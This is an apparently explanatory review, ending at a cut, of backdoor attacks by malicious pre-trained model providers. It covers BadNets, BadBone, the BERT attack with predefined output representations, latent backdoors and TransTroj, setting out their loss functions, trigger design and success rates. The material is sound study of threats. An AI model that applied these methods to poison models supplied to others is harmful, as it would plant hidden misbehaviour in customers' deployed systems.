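# Threat models for backdoors in transfer learning: a malicious model provider that knows the customer's task

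## Backdoors, transfer learning and the parts of a threat model

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. When the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, the model makes an error that the attacker chose. Otherwise it behaves normally. In image classification, the trigger may be a small white square in the corner of a photograph or a sticker on a road sign. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a face-recognition system that identifies people correctly, except that it identifies anyone wearing black-framed glasses as the administrator.

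Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, although both make a model misclassify images. For an adversarial example, the attacker usually computes a new perturbation for each image and targets a finished model that nobody has tampered with. A backdoor attacker tampers with the model before its owner puts it to use, so that it responds to a trigger, a pattern the attacker chooses and uses for every input. Backdoors also differ from conventional data poisoning, which lowers a model's overall accuracy, which the owner can notice. A backdoored model scores normally on held-out images because none of them carries the trigger. Gao and colleagues conclude that test-set accuracy cannot reveal a backdoor.

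In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to assign every triggered input to one particular class, the target class. In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any wrong class.

### Measuring a backdoor

Suppose a classifier sorts pictures into ten classes, and the test set contains 100 pictures of each. The model correctly labels 920 of the 1,000 original pictures, so its clean accuracy, the accuracy on inputs without the trigger, is 92%. The attacker chooses "automobile" as the target class and adds the trigger, a white square, to the 900 pictures of other classes. The model classifies 855 of these as automobiles, so the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class, is 95%.

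Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Transfer Learning*, write the two measures as probabilities over the data of the customer's task:

- clean accuracy = P( F(x) = y )
- ASR = P( F(T(x)) = t, given that y ≠ t )

Here F(x) is the class that the model assigns to picture x, y is the true class, T(x) is the picture with the trigger added, and t is the target class. The condition y ≠ t, which is easy to overlook, excludes pictures that already belong to the target class. The attacker achieves nothing when the model classifies a picture of an automobile with the white square added as an automobile. If such pictures counted, a perfect model that ignores the trigger would have an ASR of 10% in the example above.

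An untargeted attack has no target class, so researchers report the model's accuracy on triggered inputs or its misclassification rate, which is 100% minus that accuracy. If the model in the example labels only 130 of 1,000 triggered pictures correctly, its accuracy with the trigger is 13% and its misclassification rate is 87%. Either figure should be compared with that of a model without a backdoor on the same pictures, because a sticker hides part of the object and some of the errors would happen anyway.

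### Three ways to adapt a model

Transfer learning adapts a model trained for one task to another, mostly to save computation. According to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), training a large image network from scratch takes weeks on many processors, while adapting one takes a few hours on a single graphics processor. The model provider supplies the pre-trained model, called the backbone model, and the customer adapts it to their own task, called the downstream task. If the provider is malicious, the customer is the victim. How much of the finished classifier still comes from the provider depends on how the victim adapts the backbone model.

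Of the common methods, training a new final layer takes the least compute. The lower layers of an image network turn pixels into features, such as edges and shapes, and the last layer turns features into a score for each class. The victim replaces the provider's last layer with a new one that has one output for each class in the downstream task, and trains only that layer. Researchers call this a linear probe. Every weight that turns pixels into features still comes from the provider. But it is harder for an attacker to target a particular class, because the victim adds the layer that scores the classes after the provider has released the model.

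In full fine-tuning, the victim starts from the provider's weights, usually adds a new final layer, and trains all the weights. A backdoor therefore has to survive training that may overwrite it.

The third method changes the input images and leaves the model's weights fixed. In *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022) learn a single pattern of pixels, v, called the visual prompt, and add it to every input x, so that the frozen model receives x + v. Training adjusts only v, to raise the probability of the correct class. In the design that did best in their tests, the prompt is a frame 30 pixels wide around a 224 by 224 image, which has about 70,000 adjustable numbers. A backbone model trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, still outputs 1,000 scores, so somebody also has to supply a label mapping, which specifies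 which output stands for which downstream class. The visual prompt, frozen backbone model and label mapping together form the prompted model. The provider supplies the whole network, including its final layer, the victim makes the prompt, and either side may supply the label mapping.

Bahng and colleagues tried all three methods on the same models. The table gives accuracy in percent for ResNet-50, an ordinary image classifier trained on ImageNet, and for CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes.

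| Method | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, mean of 12 datasets | CLIP, CIFAR-10 | CLIP, mean of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New final layer | 87.7 | 72.5 | 95.0 | 83.1 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 94.1 | 84.3 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Visual prompt | 54.5 | 25.7 | 94.2 | 78.2 |

On an ordinary classifier, visual prompting works much worse than the other two methods, so a customer who can train weights has good reason to do that instead. With CLIP, which uses a text description of each class instead of an arbitrary label mapping, prompting nearly matches them on CIFAR-10. Prompting also suits customers who cannot change the model, for instance because a third party runs it behind an online interface.

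### What a threat model states

A threat model sets out who attacks whom and what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks on predictive models by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life at which the attack happens.

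Most parts of the threat model are easy to specify for a malicious model provider. The attack happens in training, before the victim has the model. The goal is what the taxonomy calls an integrity violation, in which the system gives answers that serve the attacker. The main capability is control of the model, which the provider has in full. But Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks need control both in training and at test time, since somebody has to put the trigger into the inputs. For example, a provider who ships a backdoored sign classifier gains nothing from the backdoor without also getting a sticker in front of the camera.

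The attacker's knowledge is the harder part of the threat model to specify. White-box attackers know everything about the system, while black-box attackers know almost nothing and can at most query it. The provider is a grey-box attacker, somewhere between the two, because it knows the weights perfectly at delivery but much less about what happens afterwards. Zhang and colleagues, whose threat model includes a dishonest provider, assume that the attacker targets a concept in a particular downstream task but does not know how the customer will train or what defences the customer will use. A common grey-box assumption is that the attacker has data with the same distribution as the training data. In the attacks discussed here, this substitute for the victim's data is called the shadow dataset.

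A threat model should also describe the victim. Zhang and colleagues assume a user who lacks the resources to train a model from scratch and can typically adjust only the last few layers of someone else's. This user cannot run the many defences that require training the whole network. The same backdoored model might not harm a user with the resources to run them.

An ASR is close to meaningless without these entries. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the pre-trained model was clean, and the attacker added pictures containing the trigger to the customer's own training data, where they made up a fifth of the target class. The ASR on CIFAR-10 was 92.21%, with a clean accuracy of 85.04%. A model provider who cannot alter the customer's data could not mount this attack, so the 92.21% is no guide to what such a provider can do. It is also a mistake to expect the same ASR from every malicious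 provider, since one may hold a good copy of the customer's data while another has guessed the task from a job advertisement.

### BadNets and the downloaded model

This setting builds on a distinction Gu and colleagues made between two scenarios. In the first, which they call outsourced training, the customer chooses the architecture, hands over a training set, gets weights back, and accepts the model if it does well enough on a private validation set. The attacker has the customer's training data and classes, and the customer deploys the weights unchanged. In the second, the customer downloads a trained model from an online repository and adapts it to a new task. The attacker may never have seen the data for the new task, the classes may be different, and the customer trains the model after the attacker does.

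They also checked whether the way people obtained models allowed this. The Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository of pre-trained models, listed 39 models. Of the pages it linked to, 22 gave no checksum for verifying the downloaded file. One well-known model had a checksum that did not match its file, most likely through an oversight, and none of the 24 comments under it mentioned the mismatch.

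Their main experiments used traffic signs, and the attack was very effective when training was outsourced. The network classified US signs as stop signs, speed limits or warnings, and the trigger was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. A targeted version classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limits, while its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained network. An untargeted version, trained to give a random wrong answer whenever the square appeared, classified only 1.3% of triggered signs correctly. The honestly trained network classified 82.0% of them correctly, so the square by itself lowered accuracy by 8 points.

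For the transfer experiment, Gu and colleagues simulated a victim who downloads the backdoored US network to classify Swedish signs. The victim keeps the convolutional layers, which extract the features, and replaces the final layer because the Swedish set has five classes and the US set has three. The victim then retrains all three upper layers from scratch on clean Swedish pictures. This retrains somewhat more of the network than training only a new final layer on a frozen model.

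The resulting network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network built the same way from an honest US model. Adding the yellow square lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by 13.3 points, to 61.6%, and the honest network's by 2.5 points, to 70.2%. The backdoor accounts for the difference of roughly 11 points. The difference was smaller on warning signs, where the square lowered accuracy by 22.6 points in the backdoored network and 17.3 in the honest one, so most of that loss may have little to do with the backdoor. On mandatory signs, the drops were 22.3 and 4.8 points.

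The effect was real but far weaker than in the original network. Gu and colleagues could strengthen it, but doing so lowered accuracy on clean signs. They had found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was present, and they made versions of the US model in which those neurons responded more strongly. One version produced a Swedish network with 45.1% accuracy on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean ones. The strongest version they tried reduced these to 30.8% and 59.4%, and such low accuracy on clean signs might well lead a customer to look for another model.

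None of these networks steered triggered signs towards a chosen class. This partly reflects the goal, since Gu and colleagues asked only that the transfer attack make the answer differ from an honest model's. But the design would have made steering difficult anyway. The victim kept the convolutional layers, which contained the trigger neurons, but discarded the layers that had turned their signal into an answer. The new layers were trained on clean Swedish pictures, in which the trigger neurons did not fire, so training gave their signal no particular meaning. When the yellow square appears, a strong signal arrives over untuned connections and disturbs the answer without steering it towards a particular class. Gu and colleagues confirmed that the neurons fired in the Swedish network, but this account of what happens in the new layers is an inference from how such layers learn. The attacker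 also could not have named most of the possible targets, because the US model had only one of the five Swedish classes (information, mandatory, prohibitory, warning and other).

A provider that wants to steer a victim's model to a chosen class has to anticipate what the victim will build. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack of this kind for visual prompts. Its case that the attack is practical rests on five assumptions: the provider knows the downstream task; the customer reveals that task while working with the provider to choose a model; the shadow dataset is close enough to the victim's data; the victim uses the label mapping that the provider recommends; and the victim lacks the expertise to try another.

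## How a provider can prepare a backdoor for a known task

A victim who uses visual prompts keeps all of the provider's layers, including the final ones, which the victim of the traffic-sign attack threw away. Any link the provider has trained between the trigger and a particular output therefore remains in the deployed model. The provider faces a different problem, because it never sees the prompt that the victim adds to every picture the backbone receives. In BadBone, the attack that Yang and colleagues designed, the provider makes its own prompt as a stand-in.

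Other attacks on visual prompting put the backdoor in the prompt. In *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) consider a service that sells finished prompts for a large pre-trained model. A malicious service can sell a backdoored prompt. Customers who learn their own prompt are safe from that attack, but not from BadBone.

### What the provider supplies and controls

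In BadBone, the provider gives the victim the weights of a backbone model, and the victim learns a visual prompt for it. The provider can train the backbone itself or alter an existing one. It has a shadow dataset of labelled pictures that resemble the victim's, and pictures from the backbone's original training set. It cannot touch the victim's data or interfere while the victim learns the prompt. Yang and colleagues have in mind victims with limited expertise in machine learning, such as medical research institutes and app developers.

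The provider also has some influence beyond the weights. It recommends a label mapping and gives the victim instructions for prompt learning, but the victim may ignore both.

Yang and colleagues write the prompted model as three functions applied in turn:

- F(x) = h( f( g(x) ) )

The prompt g adds its pixels to the picture x, the backbone f returns a score for each pre-training class, and the label mapping h keeps one of those scores for each downstream class. The mapping can pair classes arbitrarily, so the score for "goldfish" might stand for "automobile". The victim adjusts only the prompt's parameters φ. The provider fixes the backbone's weights θ before the victim starts.

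For the attack to succeed, the altered backbone should score well on ImageNet, because customers take that as a sign of a good general-purpose model. It should also score well on the victim's task once the victim has learned a prompt, and the prompted model should make the error the attacker chose when the trigger appears. Yang and colleagues add that the backdoor should stay inactive unless both the prompt and the trigger are present, which would make it harder to find.

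### Imitating the victim

The provider's best choice of weights depends on the victim's prompt, and the victim's best prompt depends on the weights. Yang and colleagues express this as a pair of linked minimisation problems, a form that mathematicians call bi-level optimisation:

- φ* is the prompt φ that minimises L_prompt(θ*, φ)
- θ* is the set of weights θ that minimises L_poison(θ, φ)

L_prompt is the usual cross-entropy loss for prompt learning. It is low when the prompted model gives a high probability to the correct class of each picture. L_poison is the provider's own loss for the backdoor.

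Solving the two problems exactly is hard, so the provider alternates between them. In the prompt-learning phase, it freezes the backbone and learns a prompt on the shadow dataset, as the victim will later do on the real data. In the poisoning phase, it freezes that prompt and changes the backbone's weights to lower L_poison. The changed backbone suits a somewhat different prompt, so the provider repeats both phases. At the end, it releases only the backbone.

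The provider needs only a few rounds to prepare the backdoor. On ResNet18, a small image classifier, with CIFAR-10 as the downstream task, the ASR was 79.72% after one round and 97.64% after two, compared with 17.02% for a clean backbone. More rounds made little difference. Two rounds took about 11.5 hours on a single GPU, so few providers would lack the computing power. The provider also doesn't need to have trained the original model. Yang and colleagues started from public backbones and used a sample of about 4% of ImageNet.

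The provider changes the weights last, and the victim then learns a new prompt on those weights from different pictures. The victim's prompt therefore still differs from the one the provider prepared for, but the high attack success rate (ASR) shows that the provider's stand-in prompt was close enough for the backdoor to work.

It is less clear how much the imitation contributes. Yang and colleagues argue that a simpler method could not capture the interaction between prompt and backbone, but they did not test a version that altered the backbone without a prompt. Two rounds worked better than one, but that may be because the second round doubles the weights' training on the backdoor.

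### The three-part loss

The provider's loss is a weighted sum:

- L_poison = γ · L_t + β · L_c + α · L_p

Each part is a cross-entropy, computed on a different set of pictures.

The triggered loss, L_t, installs the backdoor. The provider takes pictures from the shadow dataset, adds the trigger and relabels them as the target class t. L_t is low when the prompted model classifies them as t.

The clean loss, L_c, protects accuracy on the victim's task. It uses other pictures from the shadow dataset, without the trigger and with their correct labels.

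The pre-training loss, L_p, is computed on ImageNet pictures with their ImageNet labels. It preserves the model's accuracy on ImageNet, which a customer can check before learning any prompt.

The factors γ, β and α set how much each part counts and are equal in the main experiments. The provider trains the same weights on all three parts, so it is looking for a single backbone that behaves properly on ImageNet and on prompted pictures without the trigger, but errs on prompted pictures with it.

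For an untargeted attack, the provider only needs to change the labels in the triggered set. Yang and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. One labels every triggered picture as the next class in the list, so a bird is labelled a cat. The other gives each picture a random wrong label. On ResNet18 with CIFAR-10, the next-class scheme led to a misclassification rate of 92.38% and the random scheme to 65.06%, while an honest backbone misclassified 50.88% of the same triggered pictures. The next-class scheme probably worked better because its labels follow a fixed rule that a network can learn, whereas random labels follow no rule.

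### Results on three tasks

The main experiments use the backbones ResNet18, ResNet50 and BiT-M-RN50. BiT-M-RN50 has a similar design to ResNet50, but its makers first trained it on a much larger version of ImageNet. The downstream tasks, each with ten classes, are CIFAR-10, SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers) and EuroSAT (satellite pictures of land use).

Yang and colleagues randomly split each task's training pictures in half, giving one half to the provider as its shadow dataset and the other to the victim. Each side got 25,000 pictures for CIFAR-10, about 36,600 for SVHN and 11,000 for EuroSAT. Because both halves came from the same source, the shadow dataset was about as good as an attacker could get without stealing the victim's own data. Tests with other datasets gave more mixed results.

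The trigger was a white square covering 0.2% of the picture, in the bottom right corner. The target classes were "automobile" for CIFAR-10, the digit 1 for SVHN and "annual crop" for EuroSAT. The table gives the results of the targeted attack on ResNet50 in percent, with the figures for a ResNet50 without a backdoor in brackets.

| Downstream task | ASR | Clean accuracy on the task | Accuracy on ImageNet |
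|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.66 (12.44) | 91.04 (51.58) | 72.03 (76.15) |
| SVHN | 99.19 (22.96) | 93.16 (57.91) | 71.90 (76.15) |
| EuroSAT | 96.92 (10.68) | 95.48 (75.68) | 72.03 (76.15) |

The ASR is close to 100% on all three tasks. The other two backbones gave similar results on CIFAR-10, with an ASR of 97.64% for ResNet18 and 98.92% for BiT-M-RN50. An honest model with the BiT-M-RN50 backbone had an ASR of 11.52%. When the target class was "cat" instead of "automobile", the ASR was still between 96.90% and 98.88% on the three backbones.

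The attack lowers ImageNet accuracy by about four points. A customer who knows the accuracy of a clean ResNet50 could notice the drop. If the provider offers its own backbone, the customer has no published accuracy to compare it with, and 72% would look respectable.

Accuracy on the victim's task rises because the clean loss has trained the backbone on that task. The honest provider's baselines are low because visual prompting works poorly on ordinary classifiers. They are close to the accuracies Bahng and colleagues measured for prompted ResNet-50, 57.1% on SVHN and 78.7% on EuroSAT, so the honest provider's model is not unusually weak.

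The untargeted attack also worked on every combination of backbone and task. The backdoored models misclassified between 92.38% and 97.80% of triggered pictures, and the honest models between 23.72% and 50.88%. Most of the honest models' errors have little to do with the trigger. Honest ResNet50, for example, misclassified 49.20% of CIFAR-10 pictures with the white square and 48.42% without it. Backdoored ResNet50 misclassified 94.88% with the square and 8.08% without it. This difference between the backdoored model's own error rates measures the backdoor better than a comparison with an honest model does.

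All of these figures come from the team that designed the attack. CISPA, a German research centre for information security, lists the paper by Yang and colleagues without a journal or conference, so the figures may not have been peer reviewed.

The ASR also needs careful interpretation, because Yang and colleagues seem to count pictures already in the target class. In one test, they trained ResNet18 with the clean loss alone, which gives it no backdoor. It classified 93.04% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and had an ASR of 10.24%, which is about the share of the test set that belongs to the target class, automobiles.

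This hardly matters when the attack success rate is very high. Suppose the victim's 5,000 test pictures include 500 automobiles, and all 500 counted as successes in the 98.66%. Then the attack succeeded on 4,433 of the other 4,500 pictures, which is 98.5%. It matters much more for weak attacks and for tasks with few classes.

Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, therefore report a stricter measure, Flip-ASR, next to the plain ASR:

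- Flip-ASR = (number of pictures with y ≠ t, F(x) ≠ t and F(T(x)) = t) / (number of pictures with y ≠ t)

Under Flip-ASR, a picture counts as a success only if its true class is not the target and the model assigns it to the target with the trigger but not without it. On tissue slides sorted into "tumour" and "no tumour", one older attack that Jin and colleagues tested had an ASR of 57.02% and a Flip-ASR of 1.89%. Nearly all of its apparent success came from slides that the model would have put in the target class even without the trigger.

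### Why the provider needs labelled data for the task

Yang and colleagues tested what each part of the loss does by altering the backbone using only some parts at a time. They used ResNet18 and CIFAR-10. Accuracies are in percent, and the row for all three parts comes from a version that gave the triggered loss extra weight.

| Parts of the loss in use | Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ImageNet |
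|---|---|---|
| None (honest backbone) | 54.10 | 69.76 |
| All three | 87.10 | 65.67 |
| Triggered and clean | 86.02 | 5.78 |
| Triggered and pre-training | 10.50 | 66.54 |
| Triggered only | 10.48 | 3.13 |

Without the pre-training loss, the backbone can barely classify ImageNet pictures. The victim's prompted model would still work, but anyone who tested the backbone first would reject it.

Without the clean loss, by contrast, the backbone looks fine on ImageNet, but a customer who learns a prompt for a ten-class task gets only 10.50% accuracy, about what guessing would give. No customer would deploy that, so the backdoored model would never process real inputs.

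The collapse probably happens because, without the clean loss, every CIFAR-10 picture that the backbone sees in the poisoning phase carries the label "automobile". The network can then minimize the triggered loss by answering "automobile" to anything that looks like a prompted CIFAR-10 picture, with or without the white square. The version trained on the triggered loss alone has an ASR of 100.00% and a clean accuracy of 10.48%, as one would expect from a model that calls everything an automobile. If this explanation is right, its Flip-ASR would be close to zero, because the trigger would change hardly any answers. The clean loss trains the backbone to give the right answer when the square is absent, so the square becomes the only difference between the pictures it should classify correctly and those it should call automobiles.

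The clean loss also depends on the provider's knowledge of the task, because computing it requires pictures with their true labels. The provider's imitation of prompt learning requires true labels too. For a targeted attack, the triggered loss requires only suitable pictures, since the provider relabels them all. BadBone, as Yang and colleagues built it, therefore requires the provider to know the customer's classes and have pictures sorted into them, not just to know that the customer works with satellite pictures.

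The poisoning phase did not need many such pictures. The ASR was 98.60% with 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean pictures, and 91.44% with 10,000 of each. But that test reduced only the data for changing the weights. The prompt-learning phase uses the whole shadow dataset, so the test does not show that 2,000 pictures are enough for the whole attack. Leaving out the clean loss entirely also does not show how accurate the provider's labels have to be.

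Jin and colleagues found separate evidence that the attacker has to train the model on the honest task as well as on the backdoor. In their setup, the victim fine-tunes all the weights and uses no visual prompt. They call their attacker task-conditioned, meaning that it anticipates the family of tasks and the meaning of the target class well enough to collect a small labelled dataset. For example, if the victim wants to detect pneumonia, the attacker might gather chest X-rays of pneumonia from a public source.

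Their test used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and a downstream task of sorting aerial pictures into 45 classes. As they planted the backdoor, the ASR passed 90% while the model's clean accuracy on the task was still around 20%. They saved versions of the model at different points in this training that had similarly strong backdoors but very different clean accuracy, then fine-tuned each one on clean pictures, as a victim would. Versions with higher clean accuracy before fine-tuning tended to have a higher ASR afterwards, with a correlation of 0.54.

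That moderate correlation accounts for about 30% of the variation. The more accurate versions had presumably also trained for longer, so task accuracy may not be the whole cause. Jin and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning tends to overwrite a backdoor, but less easily when the backdoor uses the same features as the task.

Jin and colleagues also ran older attacks on the same task, and the results suggest that a backdoor survives fine-tuning better when the provider has trained the model on that task. One older attack, FAB, had an ASR of 97.25% before the victim's fine-tuning and 22.40% afterwards. Its clean accuracy before fine-tuning was only 2.76%. Jin and colleagues' own attack had a clean accuracy of 92.21% when they planted the backdoor, and an ASR of 87.05% after fine-tuning. But training on the task is not enough by itself. Another attack, Hibernated Backdoor, reached a clean accuracy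 of 68.12% but had an ASR of only 12.30% after fine-tuning.

In both studies the provider needs labelled data, but for different reasons. In BadBone, the victim never changes the weights, so nothing overwrites the backdoor, and the provider needs the labels to keep the prompted model accurate enough to use. A victim who fine-tunes all the weights can restore accuracy without the provider's help. In that case, the labels help the backdoor survive the fine-tuning.

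### Other prompt shapes and another architecture

In the main experiments, the provider and the victim both used a frame around the picture as the prompt. A provider can't be sure the victim will choose that shape, so Yang and colleagues kept the ResNet18 backbone they had altered for frames and let the victim learn a square patch of pixels instead, in either a fixed or a random position. With the fixed patch, the ASR was 97.28%, almost the same as with the frame. Clean accuracy stayed higher than with an unaltered backbone for both kinds of patch.

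Switching from the frame to a patch 30 pixels wide reduces the prompt from about 70,000 adjustable numbers to 2,700, by Bahng and colleagues' formula for patch size. If the backdoor depended on the details of the provider's stand-in prompt, replacing it with one 26 times smaller should have done more damage. A plausible explanation is that training with the clean loss has already taught the backbone most of the task, so the victim's prompt needs to add little and its exact form matters less. The attacker therefore doesn't need to guess the prompt's shape. The result also adds to the doubt about how much carefully imitating the victim contributes.

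The trigger's position also mattered little. When Yang and colleagues moved the white square from the corner, which lies in the area the frame covers, to the centre of the picture, the ASR on ResNet18 was 99.04%.

They also applied the attack to a different network design, a ResNeXt trained on 3.5 billion Instagram photographs. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 92.47%, against 4.55% for the honest model, and clean accuracy was 78.27%, against 62.10%. This test involves a different kind of transfer from the patch experiment, in which the victim received a backbone that the provider had prepared for frames. Here the provider ran the whole attack again on the new network. The result shows that the method is not specific to the ResNet family, but it is not evidence that a backdoor in one backbone would carry over to another.

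The most important gap is the lack of a test on CLIP, the model that suits visual prompting best. Yang and colleagues expect their method to work on CLIP's image encoder with a different clean loss, but they leave this to future work. They tested only backbones that a well-informed customer would probably have preferred to adapt another way.

### The two conditions

In their limitations section, Yang and colleagues name two of the attack's five assumptions as conditions. The provider must know the downstream task, and the customer must use the given label mapping. They concede that the attack may work less well if the customer departs from the mapping. They think both conditions are realistic because the customer collaborates with the provider and lacks expertise.

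## What the attacker must know about the task and its adaptation

BadBone works only if the provider knows the downstream task, but researchers have also built backdoors that don't require this knowledge. A provider with no information about the task can make the victim's model err, but can't predict which wrong answer it will give. To choose the answer, the provider usually needs to know only one class that the victim will use. Whether the backdoor remains when the victim deploys the model depends largely on which weights the victim trains.

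### No knowledge of the task

In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) attacked language models such as BERT. BERT adds a special token to the start of every text, and customers commonly use BERT's output for that token, a list of 768 numbers, as a summary of the whole text. A customer who wants a spam filter adds a small layer that turns the summary into "spam" or "not spam", and fine-tunes the model on labelled emails.

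An attacker who doesn't know the customer's classes has no label to attach the trigger to, so Shen and colleagues attach it to the summary instead. They pick a fixed list of numbers, V, such as 768 ones, which they call a predefined output representation. They then train the model to output V as the summary of any text that contains the trigger word.

The attacker starts with two copies of the clean model, keeps one unchanged as a reference and alters the other. The loss has one form for clean texts and another for triggered ones:

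- clean text: L = sum over all tokens i of MSE( T_i , T_i′ )
- triggered text: L = MSE( T_0 , V ) + sum over the other tokens i of MSE( T_i , T_i′ )

T_i is the altered copy's output for token i, T_i′ is the reference copy's output for the same token, T_0 is the summary, and MSE is the mean squared error. The altered model therefore behaves like the original except in the summary it produces for triggered texts. Neither formula contains a class label, so the attacker can use any ordinary text.

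The customer's new layer computes its scores as W·V + B, where W and B are the layer's weights. Every triggered text produces roughly the same V and so ends up in the same class. But W and B are set when the customer trains the layer, and they depend on its random starting values and the customer's data. The attacker can find out which class the trigger leads to only by sending triggered texts to the finished system.

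That is enough for an untargeted attack, since the trigger changes the answer for any text that belongs to a class other than the one it leads to. For a targeted attack, Shen and colleagues plant several triggers, each with its own list of numbers, and hope that one leads to the class they want. With two classes, they can use V and −V. Suppose a positive score means "spam", W·V is 3 and B is 0.2. The first trigger then scores 3.2, which means "spam", and the second scores −2.8, which means "not spam".

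For more classes, they divide the list into three blocks and fill each block with either 1 or −1, which gives eight lists, one for each of eight triggers. Over ten repetitions, the eight triggers together reached 95% and 90% of the classes on two four-class tasks, and 67.8% on a nine-class task. A provider who wants one particular class out of nine would therefore succeed about two times in three, if all classes are equally easy to reach. With 16 triggers, the attack reached 82% of the nine classes.

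Shen and colleagues credit the even spacing of the lists, but the number of triggers probably matters more. If eight triggers each landed on a class at random, they would reach on average 90% of four classes and 61% of nine, not much less than the measured figures. Sixteen would reach 85% of nine classes, slightly more than Shen and colleagues measured. Spacing can also reduce the number of classes reached. Another arrangement, in which neighbouring lists differ in only one block, reached 45.6% of the nine classes with nine triggers.

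The backdoor survives ordinary fine-tuning reasonably well. Shen and colleagues compared six of their triggers with the same triggers in NeuBA, an earlier attack of the same kind, placing each trigger once at the start of the text. The triggers in their own attack had an average ASR of 78.3%, ranging from 59.8% to 98.7%, while the three versions of NeuBA averaged between 30.6% and 36.1%. Nobody had chosen a target class beforehand, so these figures presumably refer to whichever class each trigger reached.

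The attacker also relies on the customer having little data. Most triggers began to weaken when the customer fine-tuned on 128,000 texts, and 512,000 texts neutralised the attack. Repeated passes over a small dataset had much less effect. Shen and colleagues found that most classification datasets on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models and data, had fewer than 100,000 examples, so many customers would have too little data to remove the backdoor by accident.

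### One known class

*Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack, called a latent backdoor, in which the attacker also knows a class that the victim will use. In one example, the provider offers a model that recognises celebrities, and a company adapts it to recognise its employees. The provider wants the adapted model to identify any picture with the trigger as one particular employee, who is not among the celebrities. The provider needs some photographs of that employee and some of other people, but none of the company's data.

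The provider begins by giving the model a temporary final layer that includes the employee, and retrains it on the photographs. It then computes the trigger, a small square whose pixels make any picture resemble the employee at one of the model's internal layers, K. A white square would not do, because the pattern has to produce particular features. Next, the provider changes the weights to bring the resemblance closer, using the loss

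- J = ℓ( y, F(x) ) + λ · D( F_K( T(x) ), φ )

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, which keeps the model accurate. In the second, F_K(T(x)) is layer K's output for a triggered picture, φ is its typical output for clean pictures of the employee, and D measures the distance between the two. λ sets the weight of the second term. After this training, the provider restores the original final layer, so that the employee no longer appears among the model's outputs. It then releases the model with advice on which layers the customer should freeze.

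The customer unknowingly completes the backdoor by training its new layers on genuine photographs, which teaches them to map the employee's features to the employee's name. A triggered picture of anyone else has nearly the same features at layer K, so the new layers give it the same name. In Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign attack, the trigger's signal didn't correspond to any class the victim's new layers had learned, but Yao and colleagues' trigger produces features like those of a class that the new layers learn to recognise.

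With at most 50 pictures of the target class, the ASR was 96.6% for handwritten digits and 100% for traffic signs, faces and irises. With a single picture, the average ASR was 92.4% for faces but only 46.6% for digits. The attack also lowered clean accuracy on faces from 97.4%, for a model adapted from a clean original, to 91.8% with the larger set of pictures and 90.2% with a single one.

A provider who isn't sure of the target class can prepare for several. Yao and colleagues imagined an attacker who wants to impersonate a future US president and plants a backdoor for each likely candidate. The attack success rate stayed close to 100% with up to three targets and fell to 60% with nine.

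Even if the provider is right about the class, the backdoor fails if the provider is wrong about the adaptation. In the face experiment, the model had 16 layers, and the provider tied the trigger to the 14th. The ASR was 100% when the victim trained only the last two layers. It dropped to 0% when the victim also trained any layer before the 14th, so removing the backdoor didn't require training all the layers.

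This is probably because the lower layers make a triggered picture resemble the employee. Training them on clean pictures changes the features that the trigger produces, and nothing in the victim's data restores the resemblance. The resemblance also seems delicate, since on traffic signs, 100 randomly generated trigger patterns all had an attack success rate below 20%, even though the provider trained the model on them in the same way.

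With the same provider, target and pictures, the attack's success rate can be 100% or 0% depending on which layers the customer trains. The provider can't easily avoid this by choosing an earlier layer for the attack. When Yao and colleagues tried, the success rate fell sharply, which they attribute to the very large outputs of the early layers. So the attack relies on the customer following the provider's advice about which layers to train. Many would, because tutorials from Google and Facebook recommended training only the last layer, and a customer with little data loses accuracy by training more.

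BadEncoder (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2022) has a similar weakness. It attacks image encoders, models that turn a picture into a list of features, or embedding. The attacker collects pictures of the target class and trains the encoder to give triggered pictures the same embedding as those pictures. *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that BadEncoder achieves a high ASR when the victim leaves the encoder unchanged. Wang and colleagues reran it against victims who fine-tuned all the weights, using three models and six tasks, and the ASR was below 10% in 13 of the 18 combinations. They were promoting a rival attack, so an independent test would be better evidence, but the result fits what Yao and colleagues found.

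### A trigger that survives full fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues' own attack, TransTroj, requires much the same knowledge as BadEncoder but still works when the victim trains every weight. The provider downloads ten pictures of the target class, such as sunflowers, and averages their embeddings to get a reference r. It also needs a large collection of other pictures, which need no labels.

The provider works on the trigger before it touches the model. The trigger, t, is a faint pattern over the whole picture, and the provider adjusts it until the clean model F already gives triggered pictures an embedding close to r. Only then does it change the weights. The altered model F̃ should score as high as possible on

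- average similarity of F̃(x + t) and r, plus λ times the average similarity of F̃(x) and F(x)

The first part strengthens the link between the trigger and sunflowers, and the second keeps the embeddings of clean pictures as they were.

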